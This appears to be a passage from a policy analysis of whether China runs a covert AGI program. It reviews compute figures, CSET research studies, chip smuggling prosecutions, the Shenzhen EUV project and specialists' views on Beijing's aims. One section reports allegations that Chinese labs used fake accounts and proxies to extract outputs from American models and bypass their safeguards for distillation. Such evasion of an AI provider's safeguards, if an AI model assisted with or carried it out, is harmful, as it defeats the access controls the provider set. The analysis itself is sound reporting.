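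The largest American training run in Luong's comparison, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The largest Chinese one, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, used about 1.5 × 10²⁵, or about 3% as many. These figures come from public data, so they could not include a hidden run. But they make a hidden run on the American scale less plausible, because it would have needed over thirty times as much compute as China's largest public run, at a time when Chinese companies were short of chips. Luong leaves open whether China prefers its approach or has merely adapted to the shortage, in which case a better supply of chips could change the strategy.

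A Chinese analyst looking for an American Manhattan Project would find more evidence than Helberg did for a Chinese one. A congressional commission has called for such a project by name. In November 2025, Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program that uses AI to speed up scientific research, and in the order he compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But the analyst would be going well beyond this evidence in concluding that Washington was secretly building AGI.

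### State-backed research in the open

The best public evidence that the Chinese state supports AGI research comes from William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China, and his colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They read what Chinese scientists and officials publish in Chinese, which few American commentators do.

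*China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021), an article in the defense journal *PRISM*, describes a state program to bring AI and neuroscience together. Its researchers map the connections between brain cells, build devices that link brains to computers, and try to reproduce the brain's computations in software. Hannas and Chang identified 30 institutes that specialized in at least one of these fields. Of the 561 Chinese papers they examined, 352 dealt with abilities on their list, such as planning, imagination and intuitive understanding. One research park in Shanghai had a budget of $1.5 billion, with another $2.85 billion promised.

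Several of the scientists involved want to build general AI or superintelligence. In an earlier survey by Hannas and Chang's team, 74 percent of the Chinese AI scientists who responded thought that brain-inspired AI would lead to general AI. Huang Tiejun, who heads the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, told a conference in Puerto Rico in 2019 that humanity should "absolutely" build superintelligence. In 2020 the science ministry and the Beijing city government set up the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), with plans for about 1,000 researchers.

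All of this is good evidence that the state funds work that some of its scientists hope will produce AGI, but none of it was secret. Hannas and Chang drew on government plans, lists of research grants, institutes' websites and the Party's own theoretical journal, and remark that China "is not reticent about announcing these plans." Huang made his case for superintelligence to an international audience.

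Hannas and Chang also thought China was unlikely to reach AGI by the brain-inspired route within five years, and found no sign of breakthroughs in key areas in the open literature. During those five years, which ended in November 2026, the Chinese systems that came closest to the American frontier were large language models, which companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba developed mostly in the open.

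In 2023 CSET published a larger study that tested whether real research backed China's talk of general AI. Hannas and three colleagues listed a dozen categories of work that might lead to AGI, including memory, reasoning, robotics and artificial emotion. They searched journal databases in Chinese and English for papers published mainly from 2018 to 2022, had an expert help sort the results, and used the authors, grants and keywords of the most interesting papers to find more. They discarded thousands of papers on routine applications such as self-driving cars and facial recognition, which left 850.

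The 850 papers had more than 2,000 authors. Sixty-one of the papers discussed AGI itself without addressing a particular technical problem. The team concluded that China's claims to be working toward AGI "are genuine and must be taken seriously."

The number of papers alone doesn't support that conclusion. The team searched for research that might lead to AGI, and many of its categories, such as computer vision and reinforcement learning, are standard subjects in any large computer science department. A similar search of American, British or Japanese journals would presumably also find hundreds of papers. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether 850 is more than a large research system would ordinarily produce. The team acknowledges that it chose the papers based on expert opinion that outsiders can't reproduce.

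The study also reports that five Beijing institutions account for 587 papers, or 70 percent of the total. That figure is probably too high, because it adds up each institution's papers and so counts a paper twice if its authors work at two of the five. By CSET's own averages, a typical paper lists about 1.7 Chinese institutions. Two of the five, the Institute of Automation and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, share senior staff. Beijing is no doubt still the main center, but the research looks less like a single project than the 70 percent figure suggests.

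The evidence about institutions is stronger than the paper count. BIGAI became the host of a national key laboratory of general AI in October 2022, and Beijing's city government had announced a "general AI innovation park" a year earlier. The laboratory's name is evidence that the state has at least some interest in general AI.

The goal is less clear. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". Luong writes that Chinese documents use it for broadly capable systems without equating them with human intelligence, and that the government cares most about productivity and uses in particular industries. For this, Luong cites an earlier study by Hannas's own team. Huang clearly meant something more ambitious, but an official who approves a budget for "general AI" may be thinking of better factory robots.

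The phrase "first-mover advantage" also needs careful reading. According to the 2023 study, the government's 2017 plan links it to general AI. But the passage that Hannas and Chang quote in their earlier article refers to a first-mover advantage in "artificial intelligence development" as a whole. They write that the phrase makes them think of a country using an early lead in AI to improve its AI further, until nobody can catch up, but the quoted words don't require that interpretation.

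Wuhan is the other place that Hannas and his colleagues have studied closely. The 2023 study mentions limited data suggesting that Beijing may do the research while other cities, especially Wuhan, test and deploy it. Peking University and the Wuhan city government founded a joint AI institute there in late 2022, with BIGAI's director as chief scientist. One of CSET's sources for the institute was a recruitment notice on a student careers website. In 2025 CSET published a separate report on Wuhan, which describes a citywide rollout of "embodied" AI, which learns from the physical world, as an alternative path to AGI. This could be a serious route to more capable AI, and controls on advanced chips would obstruct it less. It would also be a poor way to hide a project, because it puts AI into the factories and public services of a city with more than ten million people.

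The foreign connections also point away from secrecy, since scientists on a secret state program would not normally publish with colleagues in the United States. Sixty-six papers in the 2023 study list an American institution. Authors claimed an affiliation with the University of California, Los Angeles, 28 times, largely because BIGAI's director had run a research center there for 18 years.

Open research can still supply people and ideas for secret work. Wang Feiyue, one of the ten most prolific authors in the CSET collection, also holds a senior post at the National University of Defense Technology, a military university. This overlap is normal, since American universities have long done research for the Pentagon too, but it means that the Chinese government could easily find staff for a classified program if it wanted one. Hannas and his colleagues warn that countries typically don't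 share strategic research and that publications "may not deliver the full picture". They are right that their method could miss a secret program, but that isn't evidence that one exists.

Their policy advice is moderate. They consider "trust-based agreements that cannot be verified" risky, along with one-sided limits on AGI, but they favor contact with the Chinese scientists they study. They also warn that a country that can't see what its rival is doing will start to spy, which drives research further underground. Their example is the supposed "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defense officials said that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Obsolete uses the same example and adds that the Soviets turned out to have four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens.

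### What the US government has said

The US government publishes two regular assessments relevant to the question. In the March 2025 Annual Threat Assessment, the intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. They also described Chinese work on generative AI, surveillance and weapons. The Pentagon's annual reports on China's military describe how the People's Liberation Army plans to use AI in what it calls "intelligentized" warfare, for example to search large amounts of data for weak points in an opponent's forces.

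These judgments support the view that China wants to lead in AI and will use it for war, but they don't show that it has a secret AGI program. China could become the most influential AI power by selling cheap, useful models to the rest of the world, roughly the strategy Luong describes. Its military could also adopt AI throughout its forces without trying to build anything as capable as a human expert. And if AGI research were going on in a civilian laboratory, a report on China's military might not mention it.

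Testimony from 2026 is more informative about whether China has centralized its AI work. In April, Yusuf Mahmood described a forced merger of China's chips and researchers only as a future possibility. He was making the strongest case he could about Chinese misconduct, so if he had known of a credible public report of a central AGI project, he would have had good reason to mention it.

In December 2025, Reuters reported on a secret Chinese program, nicknamed the "Manhattan Project," to build chipmaking machines rather than AGI. The program shows that Beijing can keep a large technical project quiet for years, but also that reporters can find out about it.

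### What silence can show

The absence of public evidence is a strong reason to doubt that a secret program exists only if such a program would probably have been exposed. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that China has a secret AGI program. Suppose US intelligence would have a 70 percent chance of discovering it, and a discovery would have a 50 percent chance of becoming public through an announcement or a leak. The program would then have a 35 percent chance of becoming publicly known, so after hearing nothing, the reader should lower the estimate from 30 percent to about 22 percent.

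An official who could read the classified files, and found nothing in them, should lower the same estimate to about 11 percent. The official can rule out a discovery that the government kept to itself, and the ordinary reader can't. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that nobody ever reports a program that doesn't exist. Altman's story suggests that this is too generous.)

The chance that a discovery would become public is hard to guess. The State Department's accusation about the 2020 nuclear test suggests that this administration is willing to make such charges even when the public evidence is weak. Proof of a secret AGI program would also have helped those who wanted tighter export controls, more money for AI or no slowdown. But the agencies might keep quiet to protect an informant inside the project, whose information would be more useful to them than publicity.

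Hannas and Chang doubt that American intelligence agencies would notice a secret program. They argue that the agencies were built to steal secrets and are badly equipped to follow scientific trends. This is a bigger problem for tracking China's open research than for finding a hidden project, which would require stealing secrets. But the agencies would still need to read scientific journals to know whom to spy on.

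A project on the scale of the original Manhattan Project would need huge numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and hundreds of specialists, so several years with no public sign of one would be fairly good evidence against it. But twenty researchers testing a new training method inside an existing laboratory might leave no public trace, so the same absence would be almost no evidence against a project that small.

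A lack of scientific papers can sometimes be a sign of secret work. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through American and British journals for reactions to a discovery he had helped make about uranium. He found that the leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Without any leaked information, he concluded that they were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin in April.

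An analyst could try the same with China. CSET recorded the names and institutions of about 1,760 Chinese authors before the current AI boom and made its data available for inspection, so later publications could be compared against it. If dozens of these authors stopped publishing at about the same time, and none turned up at a private company, that would be better evidence of a secret program than anything Altman or the commissioners have offered. It would be harder to interpret than in 1942, because scientists now also stop publishing when they join companies that guard commercial secrets, as many American AI researchers have.

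## Evidence that Chinese firms and agencies evade foreign controls

Chinese companies and their suppliers have smuggled chips, disguised who was ordering them, and allegedly used fake accounts to copy American models. The evidence ranges from guilty pleas and a jury verdict to a competitor's allegations. This is the best-documented covert conduct in Chinese AI, and people who expect Beijing to cheat on an agreement cite it.

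### Chips under false labels

The House Select Committee on the CCP listed six smuggling cases in an April 2026 report on how China gets chips, chipmaking tools and AI models. Only one, Operation Gatekeeper, had produced a guilty plea by then. In December 2025, one defendant in that case admitted smuggling and prosecutors charged two others. The case concerned at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips that the group exported, or tried to export, to China. Warehouse workers took instructions from a Chinese-language group chat, relabeled the chips with an invented brand name, "SANDKYAN", and declared them as adapters.

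The largest case was still an indictment. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, and two associates with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. They allegedly used dummy servers and fabricated documents to deceive compliance auditors. The other four cases had also reached only the stage of charges:

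- In February 2025 police in Singapore raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, three of whom prosecutors charged. The stated buyer of the servers was a shell company called Luxuriate Your Life.
- In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips in at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia.
- In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with using a Florida real estate company as a front, financed by $3.89 million in wire transfers from China.
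- In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with trying to order 750 servers worth $170 million through front companies in Thailand.

The cases with a stated value total about $2.8 billion. The 750 servers in the Thai case averaged about $227,000 each. If the other servers cost about the same and each held the standard eight chips, the cases involved roughly 100,000 chips. This crude estimate takes the prosecutors' numbers at face value and includes attempted sales. In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to tell whether prosecutors have found most of the trade or a small part of it. The legal trade may be larger than the smuggling. After Washington loosened its rules in January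 2026, Beijing approved purchases that could bring in more than 400,000 H200s.

The defendants in these cases are traders, middlemen and an American executive, not Chinese officials. They stood to make a lot of money, which explains their conduct whether or not Beijing approved. But Beijing probably could have made smuggling harder. In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese customs officers had begun checking ports for Nvidia chips, including smuggled ones, as part of a push to make companies buy Chinese chips. Presumably, Beijing could have ordered such checks earlier to help Washington and chose not to.

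Two other cases have closer links to the Chinese state. The American company Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for supplying chip design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology through front entities. The university belongs to the military, so the state itself was the customer. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working as chief technology officer of a startup in China. Seven of the 14 counts were for economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government asked for it. But Mahmood told Congress that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had prompted the thefts.

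The accusation most relevant to a covert project concerns DeepSeek. In December 2025 *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that the company was building its next big model with several thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China. The House Select Committee recounts that a senior Trump administration official confirmed this to Reuters in February. The official said the chips were probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia and that DeepSeek would probably remove the technical traces showing which chips it had used. If that is right, a leading Chinese laboratory was hiding the hardware behind a frontier model, as a covert project would also have to do. However, the source is one unnamed official, and that official also seems to have known the type of chip, the rough number and the province.

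Several thousand chips is a small number. If DeepSeek had 5,000 and ran them for 90 days at 40 percent of their rated speed, they would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is roughly twice the largest Chinese training run in Luong's comparison, but only 7 percent of xAI's run for Grok 4.

### Orders in another company's name, and chips abroad

One of the biggest known deceptions involved ordering new chips rather than smuggling finished ones. Since 2020, strict US export restrictions have barred TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, from supplying Huawei. In October 2024, researchers found a TSMC-made part inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. According to the House Select Committee, TSMC had made nearly three million of these parts for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that ordered them as its own and diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo has denied doing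 business with Huawei.

US officials estimated that Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Even if each processor needed two of the TSMC parts, as Huawei's newer 910C does, three million parts would be enough for more than seven years of production at that rate. Outsiders found good physical evidence that the parts came from TSMC when they took a processor apart, but TSMC had already made the parts by then.

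Chipmaking tools are harder to track. American officials who want to check where a machine ended up need permission from the Chinese authorities, which can take weeks or months, and Chinese security personnel escort them. The Chinese state itself is making inspection harder, which goes further than failing to stop private smugglers. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that Chinese factories were upgrading older ASML machines with secondhand parts and outside engineers, well enough to keep making fairly advanced chips. Much of China's chipmaking equipment arrived legally, though, and Chinese buyers spent $38 billion with the main foreign toolmakers in 2024.

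Chinese companies' use of foreign cloud computing is mostly not evasion of export controls, though it is often listed as such. As of April 2026, US controls did not stop a Chinese company from renting restricted chips in Malaysia or Singapore. Alibaba reportedly trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asia. ByteDance, which created TikTok, was reportedly deploying about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, in a project worth more than $2.5 billion. The committee calls this a way to bypass export controls and wants Congress to forbid it, which Congress had not yet done.

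By the same rough calculation as for DeepSeek, 36,000 B200s could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, half as many as the Grok 4 training run. The legal route offers far more computing power than the chips DeepSeek allegedly hid. But it would be a poor basis for a covert project, because the chips are in a foreign country, where an American supplier can ask questions and the host government can cut off the electricity.

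### Copying American models

American AI companies accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models, which means training other models on the answers they give. The American companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but they forbid competitors to do it, and some refuse to serve customers in China.

The House Select Committee's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (April 2025) first gave the accusation official standing. The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create its R1 model. It relied partly on OpenAI, which said that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and that R1's phrasing resembled that of its models. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, so the finding was not independent. Mahmood adds that the model underlying R1 often identified itself as ChatGPT, but a model could also learn to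 do this from the many ChatGPT answers on the public internet, which weakens the evidence.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that the company told senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April.

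The US government made similar accusations on September 8 in a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, its civilian cybersecurity agency, titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and that it took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". By US intelligence standards, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. Awareness is less than direction, but it matters here because a covert project needs only the state's knowing permission.

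Some details in the advisory cannot be right. The agencies say that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 by copying a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, and they date R1 to early 2025. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were not released until August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but the dates would still be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and build on. These mistakes don't disprove the main accusation, but they show that the agencies' claims need to be checked.

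China's own gray market provides better support. The House Select Committee found a reseller called CloseAI that advertises "model distillation training" and aims its service at users whom American platforms have repeatedly banned. Its institutional customers include Alibaba, Tencent and Peking University, though they may not have used the service for distillation. Such companies operate openly in China, so the authorities could presumably close them. The committee also notes that the traffic runs over China Telecom and China Unicom, and concludes that entities answerable to the state can access every prompt. But the routing is weak evidence of who directs the copying, because most Chinese internet traffic runs over state-owned networks and this kind of traffic is normally encrypted.

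Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on September 10, covers distillation, espionage and fraud. It accused seven China-based laboratories, including Xiaomi's, of distillation, according to a news report carried by 93.5 The Lloyd. Anthropic counted nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns and attributed 151 million of them, from May to July, to Alibaba, according to Сизов's *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (2026). Anthropic is well placed to count suspicious traffic on its own servers, but it is also a competitor that wants tighter controls on China, and outsiders can't check how it linked the accounts to particular companies.

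China's commerce ministry had already answered the agencies on September 9. It called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a normal technique that American companies use too, according to People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In the fuller Chinese text, in Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), the ministry also accused American companies of abusing their dominant position by writing broad regional restrictions into their user agreements. It threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies, and offered to discuss the matter in the two governments' AI dialogue.

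The ministry has a point about the law. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that US export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation, and the House committee asked Congress to define it as a controlled transfer of technology. The charge of double standards is weaker, because Chinese laboratories often publish their models under licenses that allow distillation, so an American company that distills one may not be breaking any terms. The ministry defended copying in general but did not mention proxies or fake accounts, or say whether Chinese companies had lied to get access.

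Huxiu's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title calls the founders of China's AI companies politically stupid, is more candid. It complains that Anthropic uses one label for breach of contract, fraudulent accounts and the secret forwarding of users' requests, but it treats the conduct as real. It blames investors with short horizons, pressure to climb performance rankings, and stock market plans. It also says that ByteDance forbade distillation because it had learned from TikTok how Washington could use a commercial dispute. If that is accurate, copying was a business choice, and fear of American retaliation led at least one company to forbid it.

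### The machine in Shenzhen

In December 2025, Reuters revealed a much larger secret, a chipmaking program that the state itself was apparently keeping hidden. Chinese engineers had built a prototype of a machine that uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest features on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines, and Western export controls have kept them out of China. The prototype is in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, according to *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), Daily Sabah's reprint of the Reuters story.

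The Central Science and Technology Commission, under Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Party's top leadership, oversaw the effort as part of a six-year government push (Ground News' *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*). The Party announced the commission only in 2023, so the commission presumably took over work already under way. Asia Times reports that Huawei coordinated a network of companies and state research institutes with thousands of engineers. Former ASML engineers helped copy the company's technology, and the builders took parts from older ASML machines.

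The organizers hid the project mainly by limiting what each person knew. Gadgetbyte Nepal's *China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own EUV Chip Machines* reports that many Huawei engineers worked on site with restricted phone use and little knowledge of other teams' work. Reuters reported that some recruits from ASML used false names inside the compound. The team finished the prototype in early 2025, so the machine stayed out of the news for most of a year and the wider effort for up to six years. The public knew that China wanted its own EUV machines but not how far it had got, though American intelligence may have known earlier.

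The project became public because people talked to reporters. NewsX (2025) notes that Reuters cited two people with knowledge of it. Many sites repeated the story, but they were relaying Reuters and so add no independent evidence. A later Reuters article on Chinese toolmakers, carried by Euronext, still attributed the information about the prototype to unnamed sources. The account is detailed and plausible, but the evidence falls well short of what a court would require.

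If this account is accurate, it describes the closest available analogue to a covert AI project. Party leaders chose a technology that advanced AI depends on, drew scattered people and companies into one effort, and kept thousands of participants quiet for years. The main difference is that China had never promised not to build an EUV machine. Secrecy was also a sensible precaution against Washington cutting off the supply of secondhand parts. An EUV machine also fits in one building and uses about a megawatt of power, while a frontier data center may need hundreds of megawatts.

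The machine had not yet produced working chips when Reuters reported on it. Beijing's target for doing so was 2028, though the sources thought 2030 was more realistic. If a treaty had banned such machines, the other parties would have learned of the breach at least two years before the machine produced working chips. But a hidden AI project might need much less time to produce something useful.

The table shows how firmly each kind of conduct is established and how close it comes to the Chinese state.

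| Conduct | Scale | Standard of proof | Role of the Chinese state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million in chips | One guilty plea, two people charged | None shown |
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion | Charged in court | None shown |
| Cadence design tools | Settlement of over $140 million | Supplier agreed to plead guilty | Military university was the customer |
| Google trade secrets | More than 1,000 files | Jury conviction | Intended beneficiary |
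| TSMC parts for Huawei | Nearly 3 million | Physical evidence; Sophgo denies a link | None shown |
| DeepSeek's Blackwell chips | Several thousand | Press report and an unnamed US official | None shown |
| Rented chips in Malaysia | About 36,000 | Press reports; legal at the time | None shown |
| Distillation | Nearly 200 million exchanges, by Anthropic's count | Alleged by competitors, asserted by US agencies | "Likely" aware |
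| EUV machine | Thousands of engineers | Unnamed sources, one news agency | Directed it |

### Whether the habit would carry over

Almost all the actions in the table violated, at most, a US law or a company's terms of service. The Chinese government never accepted those rules, so violating them is different from breaking an agreement it had made.

Strategists who expect cheating would answer that the distinction is too neat. Mahmood describes a campaign to acquire American AI "by any means necessary", and a government with that attitude might treat a treaty as one more obstacle. The front companies and relabeling warehouses would still exist after China signed. Officials who had let companies deceive foreign auditors for years might see little difference between that and deceiving foreign inspectors. This is a reasonable argument that China would be able to cheat, and I think it also has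 some force as an argument that China would be willing to.

A government that evades foreign controls may still keep a treaty it has signed. Around 1960, the United States needed titanium for a spy plane that Lockheed was building for the CIA to use against the Soviet Union, which was also the best supplier of the metal. The CIA and Lockheed bought it through third parties and dummy companies. Yet after the United States signed the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, it carried out no more of them.

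These cases differ in how strongly they suggest that China would break an AI agreement. Smugglers seeking profit would probably exist whether or not the Chinese government kept its agreements, so their crimes are very weak evidence. The government's tolerance of distillation is slightly stronger evidence. The EUV project is the strongest, because the leadership apparently ordered the secrecy itself, but a government that meant to honor an AI treaty might also have hidden a machine that its rival was trying to stop it from building.

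The list includes only conduct that someone discovered, so it can't show how much remains hidden. This weakens the argument of people who doubt the covert-project claim, who point out that much of this conduct came to light. How each case came to light is more useful. Anthropic could see the distillation on its own servers within months. Anyone who opened Huawei's processor could find the foreign parts. The EUV project took place almost entirely inside China and stayed hidden for years until insiders talked. A covert AI project using chips already in the country would be more like the EUV project, unless an agreement made China account for those chips.

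The distillation evidence also gives skeptics of the claim an argument. If the American agencies are right that copying is the core of Chinese AI development, Chinese laboratories depend on stronger American models. An agreement that stopped American companies from developing more advanced models would leave a covert project with nothing better to distill. The project would have to do the hardest research itself, using whatever chips it had managed to hide.

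## What China specialists say about Beijing's aims

A covert project would be hard and expensive without stronger American models to copy, so China's leaders would order one only if they badly wanted AGI. Until recently, most of the specialists who read Party documents and talk to Chinese officials argued that the leaders did not. Their case was strong in 2025 but is weaker now. Most of it also concerns whether China is racing to build AGI, and is little help in predicting how China would behave after signing an agreement.

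### The case that Beijing was not racing

In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk published an anonymous essay written as a debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing the United States to AGI, and a "Skeptic", who doubts it. They argue over many of the same documents, which shows that some of those documents are weak evidence for either view.

One dispute is about the term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The Politburo called for its development in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The Believer thinks this was when the leadership came to believe in AGI. The Skeptic replies that Party newspapers normally explain such announcements. A couple of months later, a *People's Daily* article contrasted general-purpose AI with specialized AI and said that it was still in its "early stages". The industry ministry then included the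 term in a funding round alongside the metaverse and brain-computer interfaces. It described projects for data centers with 1,024 chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

The funding round is probably the skeptics' best evidence, because officials who believed that Xi urgently wanted a machine smarter than any human would have asked for more than 1,024 chips. But believers can point to later signs of interest. In February 2025, Gao Wen, a laboratory director who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and called the technology a "strategic commanding height in great power competition".

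They also disagree about China's AI funding. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised one trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years for AI. The Skeptic puts this at $28 billion a year, spread over chips, robots, new materials and much else, while the American data center venture Stargate intended to spend $100 billion a year. Microsoft had put $14 billion into OpenAI, compared with the $341 million that Alibaba and Tencent had put into Zhipu, a leading Chinese laboratory also known as Z.AI.

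The Believer says that China would build giant clusters if American export controls didn't limit its access to chips. According to the Skeptic, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 alone, but they ended up in small clusters, many of them underused. This tells us more about Beijing's aims than the spending gap does, because a country may spend little on AGI simply because it can't afford more, whereas a government that wanted AGI urgently could have combined the chips already in the country. Mahmood warned Congress that Beijing might do this, but there was no visible sign that it had.

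The anonymous essay sides with the Skeptic, mainly on government policy. Its verdict applies less to company founders. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, had said outright, "Our destination is AGI." The essay adds that the verdict could change if the government or big investors pooled resources, or if the tone of public statements changed.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on AI risk, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reached a firmer conclusion in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in September 2025. They wrote that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubted it was imminent. They relied mostly on two policies. The Party's 2024 resolution on reform and modernization, which Xi helped draft, sets out how China should meet its development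 goals and overcome its technological weak points. The "AI+" initiative promotes the use of AI throughout the economy. The advisers' doubts would be the most interesting evidence here, but the article doesn't name or quote them.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, made a similar case to the House Select Committee on the same day as Mahmood. In his written statement, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (Chan, 2026), he said the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He cited the 2017 AI plan, AI+, and the latest Five-Year Plan, which makes robots and other "embodied" AI a major priority. The month before, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he had argued that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and physical machines. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion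 in 2026. The American companies' average of about $160 billion was roughly nine times Alibaba's yearly average.

Chan attributes China's approach partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a shortage of computing power and capital. If the shortage is the main cause, China could start racing as soon as it had the chips.

In his testimony, Chan also describes a "Manhattan Project-like program" in semiconductors, and the Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American controls. The leadership can therefore say in a public plan that it urgently wants a technology, but Chan found no such language about AGI. This is decent evidence about Beijing's priorities, although leaders who wanted to hide their interest in AGI would also have left such language out.

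Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argued in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread new general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, widely through their economies, and that inventing them first mattered less. He also thinks China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. If he is right, China's leaders have a reason to concentrate on adoption.

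His theory has an implication for the covert-project claim that he doesn't discuss. China could not put a secret model into thousands of factories and hospitals without revealing it, so a covert project would do little for Beijing if it mostly wants economic growth from AI. But spies, generals, weapons designers and researchers building the next model could still use a secret one.

### What changed in 2026

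The journalist Derek Thompson interviewed a dozen specialists for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) and found that their confidence in the old view was weakening by September 2026. One reason was a leaked transcript of a closed meeting with investors in May, at which Liang said he was devoted to building AGI. He had said the same in public for years, but now he was saying it privately to people whose money was at stake. Chinese researchers were also publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which would direct its own improvement without human help.

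Other laboratory leaders talk openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic in this area. By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

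The Economist made the strongest claim in September, when *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) stated that Chinese laboratories were as focused as their American rivals on creating superintelligence. The article gives no source. The blogger jacquesthibs has a different impression, that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people think, and called himself an outlier for saying so. He thinks the firms see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American work on safety.

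In an essay that Thompson quotes, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans expect it to come from a sudden, rapid advance in software. She suspects that each country favors the path it is best equipped to follow. China, for example, has factories but few advanced chips. If she is right, the two countries might disagree about what an agreement to limit AGI should cover. A cap on large training runs would restrict the American path more than the Chinese one, and China could continue much of its preferred research without breaking the agreement.

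This evidence is about companies and scientists, and the change in the state's position is harder to interpret. In early 2025 ChinaTalk described AI as one priority among many. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Thompson that it is now "far and away the technology they care the most about". But Sheehan still thinks that Xi values AI mainly for what it can do for other industries. He says that China's political leaders, unlike Americans, do not interpret every new result as a step toward AGI.

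Some Chinese academics want the state to take a larger role in AGI. Lu Chuanying, writing in June in a collection from Tsinghua University, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), describes AGI as a matter of "paramount strategic importance". He argues that treating the state as only a supporter or regulator is inadequate, given the huge investment and uncertainty involved. This is a scholar's argument, not government policy, but it is some evidence against the claim that nobody near the Chinese government is interested in AGI.

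Of ChinaTalk's two warning signs, then, the tone has partly changed. Nobody has publicly shown that the government is pulling chips and researchers together.

### The *Qiushi* article

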